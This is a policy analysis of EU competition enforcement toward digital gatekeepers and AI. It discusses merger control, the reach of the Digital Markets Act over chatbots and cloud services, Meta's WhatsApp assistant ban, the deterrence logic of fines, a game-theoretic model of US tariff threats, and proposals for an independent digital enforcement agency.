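The usual objection to stricter merger control is that it would make start-ups harder to sell and therefore harder to finance. A start-up that a gatekeeper buys has to comply with the DMA, and ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, similarly argues that this can limit the start-up's growth and the investment it can hope to get from gatekeepers. Mariniello accepts that the prospect of a sale attracts venture capital. But his rule would apply only to gatekeepers, so founders could still sell to anyone else. They might get a lower price, but part of what a gatekeeper pays may be for removing a competitor, and there is no good reason to protect that part.

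There is little evidence on the size of the effect. The five companies in SOMO's database averaged 40 acquisitions a year from 2019 to 2022, but made only 13 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. SOMO attributes the fall to tougher enforcement, especially in the United States, and to higher interest rates. Its figures can't separate the two causes or show whether the deals that didn't happen would have benefited users.

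Nazzini, in *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, objects that a reversed burden would give authorities almost unlimited discretion. He points out that companies have no guidance or case law on how to prove a merger harmless, and that efficiency arguments hardly ever succeed. This is a serious problem for Mariniello's proposal, since a burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. The Commission's April draft guidelines may help. According to Chambers, they asked merging companies to present a "theory of benefit" explaining how the gains from a deal would outweigh the harm. A gatekeeper could use such an argument under a reversed burden.

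In 2022 Carugati expected political pressure to produce too many referrals, with officials spending their time on harmless deals while companies waited up to 40 days to learn whether a review would take place. He wanted the Commission to concentrate on start-ups that share users with the buyer, lead a market likely to become critical, or offer a core platform service. The number of deals looks manageable even without such a filter, since SOMO's five companies made about 32 acquisitions a year and the Commission already handles several hundred notifications. But in-depth reviews take far more work than a first check, and officials would still have to test whatever evidence the buyer gave them.

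### The new merger guidelines

The Commission's new merger guidelines, adopted on 7 December 2026, replace texts from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they include guidance on killer acquisitions for the first time. They also explain when a merger that makes companies larger may be good for competition. Mariniello's two remedies, lowering the turnover thresholds and shifting the burden of proof to gatekeepers, would still require new legislation, because guidelines only describe how the Commission applies the Merger Regulation.

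Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies become "global champions". In February, Mariniello had opposed relaxing merger control for that purpose. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for monopolies or oligopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026). The April draft also allowed the Commission to object when an acquisition would make a dominant firm's position harder to challenge. The reform's effect will depend largely on how the Commission treats the first large European mergers. Two AI developers could now argue, for example, that they need to merge to afford enough computing power.

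The guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that involve start-ups or research projects and that the Commission considers unproblematic. The April draft required, among other conditions, that enough independent research efforts with comparable potential remain after the deal. A gatekeeper buying a small AI developer could point to the dozens of others still in business, and the dispute would then be over how many of them were comparable. The Open Markets Institute wanted dominant buyers excluded from the shield. Mariniello's proposal would go further and presume that a gatekeeper's purchase is harmful unless the gatekeeper proves otherwise.

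## Whether the Digital Markets Act and antitrust reach AI services

Merger control does not apply when a gatekeeper builds its own AI instead of buying another company's. If the gatekeeper then uses its search engine, phone software or cloud to favor that AI over competing products, the Commission has to rely on the DMA or antitrust.

The DMA could cover an AI product in three ways. A gatekeeper may build the product into a service that the Commission has already designated. The product may be a separate service in an existing category, such as virtual assistants or cloud computing. Or legislators could add a new category for AI. The Commission can designate services in existing categories by itself and update some of the duties, but a new category requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the law.

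### Search assistants, chatbots and clouds

Google Search is already a designated service, so the DMA applies to an assistant that Google builds into it. For example, Google must ask users before it combines their personal data across its services. According to the European Commission's first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), officials have been discussing with gatekeepers how this rule applies to training AI models. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify Google's obligations to its competitors, one on sharing search data and the other on giving AI services access to Android.

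The ban on self-preferencing in rankings is harder to apply. If the assistant is a separate service, Google may not favour it over other chatbots in its search results. But if the assistant is part of search, there may be no second service for Google to favour, even if users stop clicking on links to other websites. EU digital regulators left both readings open in the DMA High Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*.

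A standalone chatbot comes closest to the category of virtual assistants, which the DMA defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. A chatbot that only tells a tenant whether her landlord may raise the rent arguably falls outside that definition, while one that also books her an appointment with a lawyer fits it better. A chatbot that only answers questions may also have too few businesses offering services through it to meet the numerical test, which requires 10,000 business users. The Commission had not designated any virtual assistant by April 2026, when it promised to examine further whether some AI services belong in that category.

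Cloud computing is also an existing category under the DMA. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure fall below the DMA's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service if an investigation shows that it is an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission opened investigations into both in November 2025, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

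The Commission based its preliminary findings on AWS and Azure in June 2026 partly on the role of AI in the cloud market. It found that AI tools and partner networks had become decisive when companies choose a cloud, and that the two providers kept much of the growth in AI demand within their own ecosystems, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. On 8 December 2026 it designated both services under the DMA, which had not previously covered any cloud service. The companies have six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026).

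An AI developer that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft should therefore find it easier to leave, and the supplier is barred from using the developer's private data to compete with it. The designation doesn't amount to the regulated access to inputs that Mariniello favours, because the DMA doesn't require a cloud company to set aside scarce processors for competitors or charge them a fair price. It is also unclear whether the AI models that a cloud company rents out count as part of its cloud service.

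The Commission is separately investigating whether the existing duties suit cloud services. It may adjust them without new legislation, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. The DMA still does not cover Nvidia's chips, because hardware is not a core platform service.

### Whether AI needs its own category

Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted wider obligations for AI and cloud computing, as Kirkwood reported in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). In its April review, the Commission decided against any amendment. It had only two years of experience with the gatekeepers' duties, and it considered the existing law flexible enough to deal with AI. In their joint paper, the regulators wrote that how far the DMA covers AI services still needed clarifying, and they proposed closer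 cooperation between authorities.

In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), an early paper on the question, Yasar and co-authors argued that legislators should add certain AI software to the list of core platform services and that the Commission should treat some developers as gatekeepers. They thought generative AI systems could become gateways for the services that other companies build on them, much as app stores did, and that the existing categories might miss them. ICLE objects that a search summary, a coding tool and a rented foundation model are different services with different users and problems, so a rule that makes sense for one may be useless or harmful for another.

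ICLE's objection is convincing against a category called "AI", but it would largely not apply to a narrower one, such as foundation models that other firms rent to build applications. The narrower category would be difficult to use, though, because a gatekeeper's position has to be entrenched. Normally the company must have met the user thresholds in each of the past three years, but the lead in model quality changes hands within months. Users may stay with a popular chatbot out of habit long after its underlying model has lost that lead, so the virtual assistant category is a better place to start.

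In his recent works on the DMA and on AI, Mariniello does not say whether the DMA should cover AI services. In his March 2026 brief for Bruegel, he considered only who should enforce the EU's digital rules and expressly set aside the question of whether those rules are adequate.

### Meta's ban on other companies' assistants

In December 2025, the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's policy of keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. By mid-April 2026 it had sent Meta a second set of charges, this time proposing a temporary order to let the assistants back onto WhatsApp while the investigation continues.

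The Commission can issue a temporary order if it makes a preliminary case that Meta broke the law and shows an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. For a final decision, it must fully prove abuse, including Meta's dominance, and Meta could defend the policy by citing the cost of carrying the assistants' messages.

WhatsApp is a designated service under the DMA, so the European Commission would not have to prove dominance, but it would have to show that Meta had broken one of the DMA's rules. The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with competing messaging services, and an AI assistant that people contact through WhatsApp is not obviously one of those. The DMA's lighter burden of proof helps only against conduct that legislators foresaw. In its review, the Commission said it might rely on competition law, particularly for new practices.

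The DMA's speed advantage over antitrust is also smaller than it first appears. The Commission took thirteen months to find Apple and Meta in breach of the DMA, and Meta has appealed. It took almost as long to designate the two clouds, whose owners then have six months to comply. Ordinary antitrust cases can be far slower. The Commission began investigating Google's conduct on Android in 2015, and the EU courts have only recently settled the resulting €4.1 billion fine. But a temporary antitrust order could help a small AI developer sooner than a DMA investigation that starts from nothing, if the Commission is willing to ask for one.

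### Why fewer investigations call for higher fines

In several recent pieces, Mariniello considers whether the Commission is willing to act against American companies. The US government regards the DMA as an attack on its companies and has threatened tariffs. In Bruegel's *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2025), published a month before the first DMA fines, he argued that the Commission should raise its fines if it wanted to limit retaliation.

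He starts from deterrence. A company that expects to gain π from breaking the rules, and has a probability p of being punished, is deterred only if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain, so the fine must be at least π/p. If a breach earns a gatekeeper €300 million and the chance of punishment is 50 percent, the fine must be at least €600 million. If the chance falls to 20 percent, the fine must be at least €1.5 billion.

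Mariniello assumes that President Trump would find a €300 million fine about as unacceptable as one of €2 billion, so reducing the fine would not appease him. The Commission cannot ignore a breach that a whistleblower has exposed, but it can look for fewer breaches, since it has wide discretion over inspections and requests for information. That would lower the probability of detection, p, and the fine would have to rise to compensate. The same would happen if a member state stopped its national authority from helping for fear of US tariffs.

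The legal maximum limits how far higher fines can offset a low chance of punishment. A gatekeeper with worldwide turnover of €100 billion can be fined up to €10 billion for a first breach. If the breach earned it €2 billion and the chance of punishment were below 20 percent, even the maximum fine would not deter it.

The Commission's first DMA fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Bruegel's *How does current DMA enforcement affect digital market competition* describes these amounts as relatively small. Enforcement also appears to have slowed. Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, calculated that the Commission issued 37 percent fewer formal DMA decisions per month after Trump returned to office in January 2025. If the chance of punishment had fallen by the same proportion, fines would have to be almost 60 percent higher to deter as well as before.

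Küsters's figures are weak evidence for a political slowdown, however. His monthly rates amount to about 14 decisions in both the ten and a half months before the inauguration and the sixteen and a half months after it. He accepts that the law's natural development or a staff shortage could explain the change. He also cites reports that senior commissioners held back a fine against Google under American pressure, which would be more direct evidence.

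The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July 2026. *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target American Success* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, called the law an "extractive mechanism" and said the Trump administration had now signalled that it would no longer tolerate such fines. If Washington reacted more strongly because the fine was larger, Mariniello's assumption is wrong and smaller fines would provoke a milder reaction. But this was also Google's third large EU penalty in under a year, so Washington may have been reacting to the number of penalties rather than their size.

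### The retaliation game

In a box in his March 2026 brief, Mariniello uses game theory to show how a threat of tariffs can stop the Commission from enforcing its rules. The EU chooses whether to enforce them against American companies, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. The EU gains more from enforcement than the US loses, but a trade war would lose the EU more than it gains from enforcement. Suppose the EU gains 2 and the US loses 1 from enforcement, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the US loses 3.

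| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −3, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

The EU is better off enforcing its rules whatever the US does, since its payoff is 2 rather than 0 in one case and −3 rather than −5 in the other. The US is better off without tariffs, whether or not the EU enforces. The EU therefore enforces its rules, and the US accepts a loss of 1 without imposing tariffs.

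The result changes if the US can commit to imposing tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even when doing so hurts the US. The EU then gets −3 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. The US ends up with 0 instead of −1 and never has to impose a tariff.

An independent agency would remove the EU's option of giving in. The US could then choose only between payoffs of −4 and −1, and tariffs would no longer gain it anything. Mariniello expects the US to keep making threats but not to maintain the tariffs for long. In January 2026, for example, the US State Department threatened Britain after the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X. He considers that threat empty because the British government has no power over Ofcom's investigations.

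This depends on how firm the American commitment is. Mariniello first assumes that the US will retaliate even when it hurts itself, and then expects it to relent once retaliation has become pointless. If it doesn't relent, the agency leaves the EU with a payoff of −3, while the Commission could have had 0 by giving in. With these numbers, binding the EU in this way is better than giving in only if the US is more than 60 percent likely to back down. A president who gains votes from a tariff fight may also weigh its costs differently. However, the game covers only one round, and giving in once may invite more threats.

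### From one digital authority to an agency for online content

Mariniello at first wanted to take digital enforcement away from the Commission entirely. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (September 2025), he proposed a single agency to enforce the DMA, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal and harmful online content. The Commission might still choose the gatekeepers, but the agency would investigate and punish breaches. He called this "burning the bridge", after an army that destroys its own line of retreat. He also worried that enforcement could be too harsh, because a political Commission could be tempted to use the rules against foreign companies to help European ones.

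Six months later he recommended an agency for the DSA only. He still thought independence would make DMA enforcement less prone to political distortion, but he now judged that the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. The DMA grew out of the Commission's antitrust cases, and the officials who enforce it work closely with those who handle antitrust and mergers. Separating them could lead two authorities to punish a company for the same conduct. Moving antitrust to the agency as well would require all member states to agree to change the EU Treaty. An agency with the DMA's broad powers would also be open to legal challenge, because EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over.

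Mariniello objects to an agency for the AI Act because the law is still changing. Legislators added its rules for general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission proposed further amendments in November 2025, before the act had fully taken effect. Moving enforcement to an agency would deprive the Commission of expertise it needs to write the rules. The DSA is more settled, and he thinks it faces the most political pressure because it affects free speech.

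The WhatsApp dispute supports Mariniello's caution about the DMA. Meta's treatment of AI assistants could fall under either the DMA or antitrust law, and the Commission could choose the one that fitted better. An agency that could enforce only the DMA would have had to stretch the DMA's rules or refer the case to another authority.

Küsters nevertheless wants an independent authority for the DMA itself, with a fixed mandate and a protected budget like those of the European Central Bank. He argues that if the EU lets trade talks influence its treatment of American platforms, companies will expect the same under the AI Act. The authority would take over only breach cases, so the Commission could presumably keep designating gatekeepers. This arrangement resembles Mariniello's earlier plan. It would reduce the legal risk but not the overlap with antitrust.

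The strength of Küsters's case depends on how often the Commission gives in, and Mariniello concedes there is little evidence of this, partly because investigations that officials chose not to open are hard to observe. Since Küsters wrote in May 2026, the Commission has fined Google and designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds despite the American threats. A new authority would also come too late for the first disputes over those clouds, since Mariniello expects even his DSA agency to take three to four years to set up.
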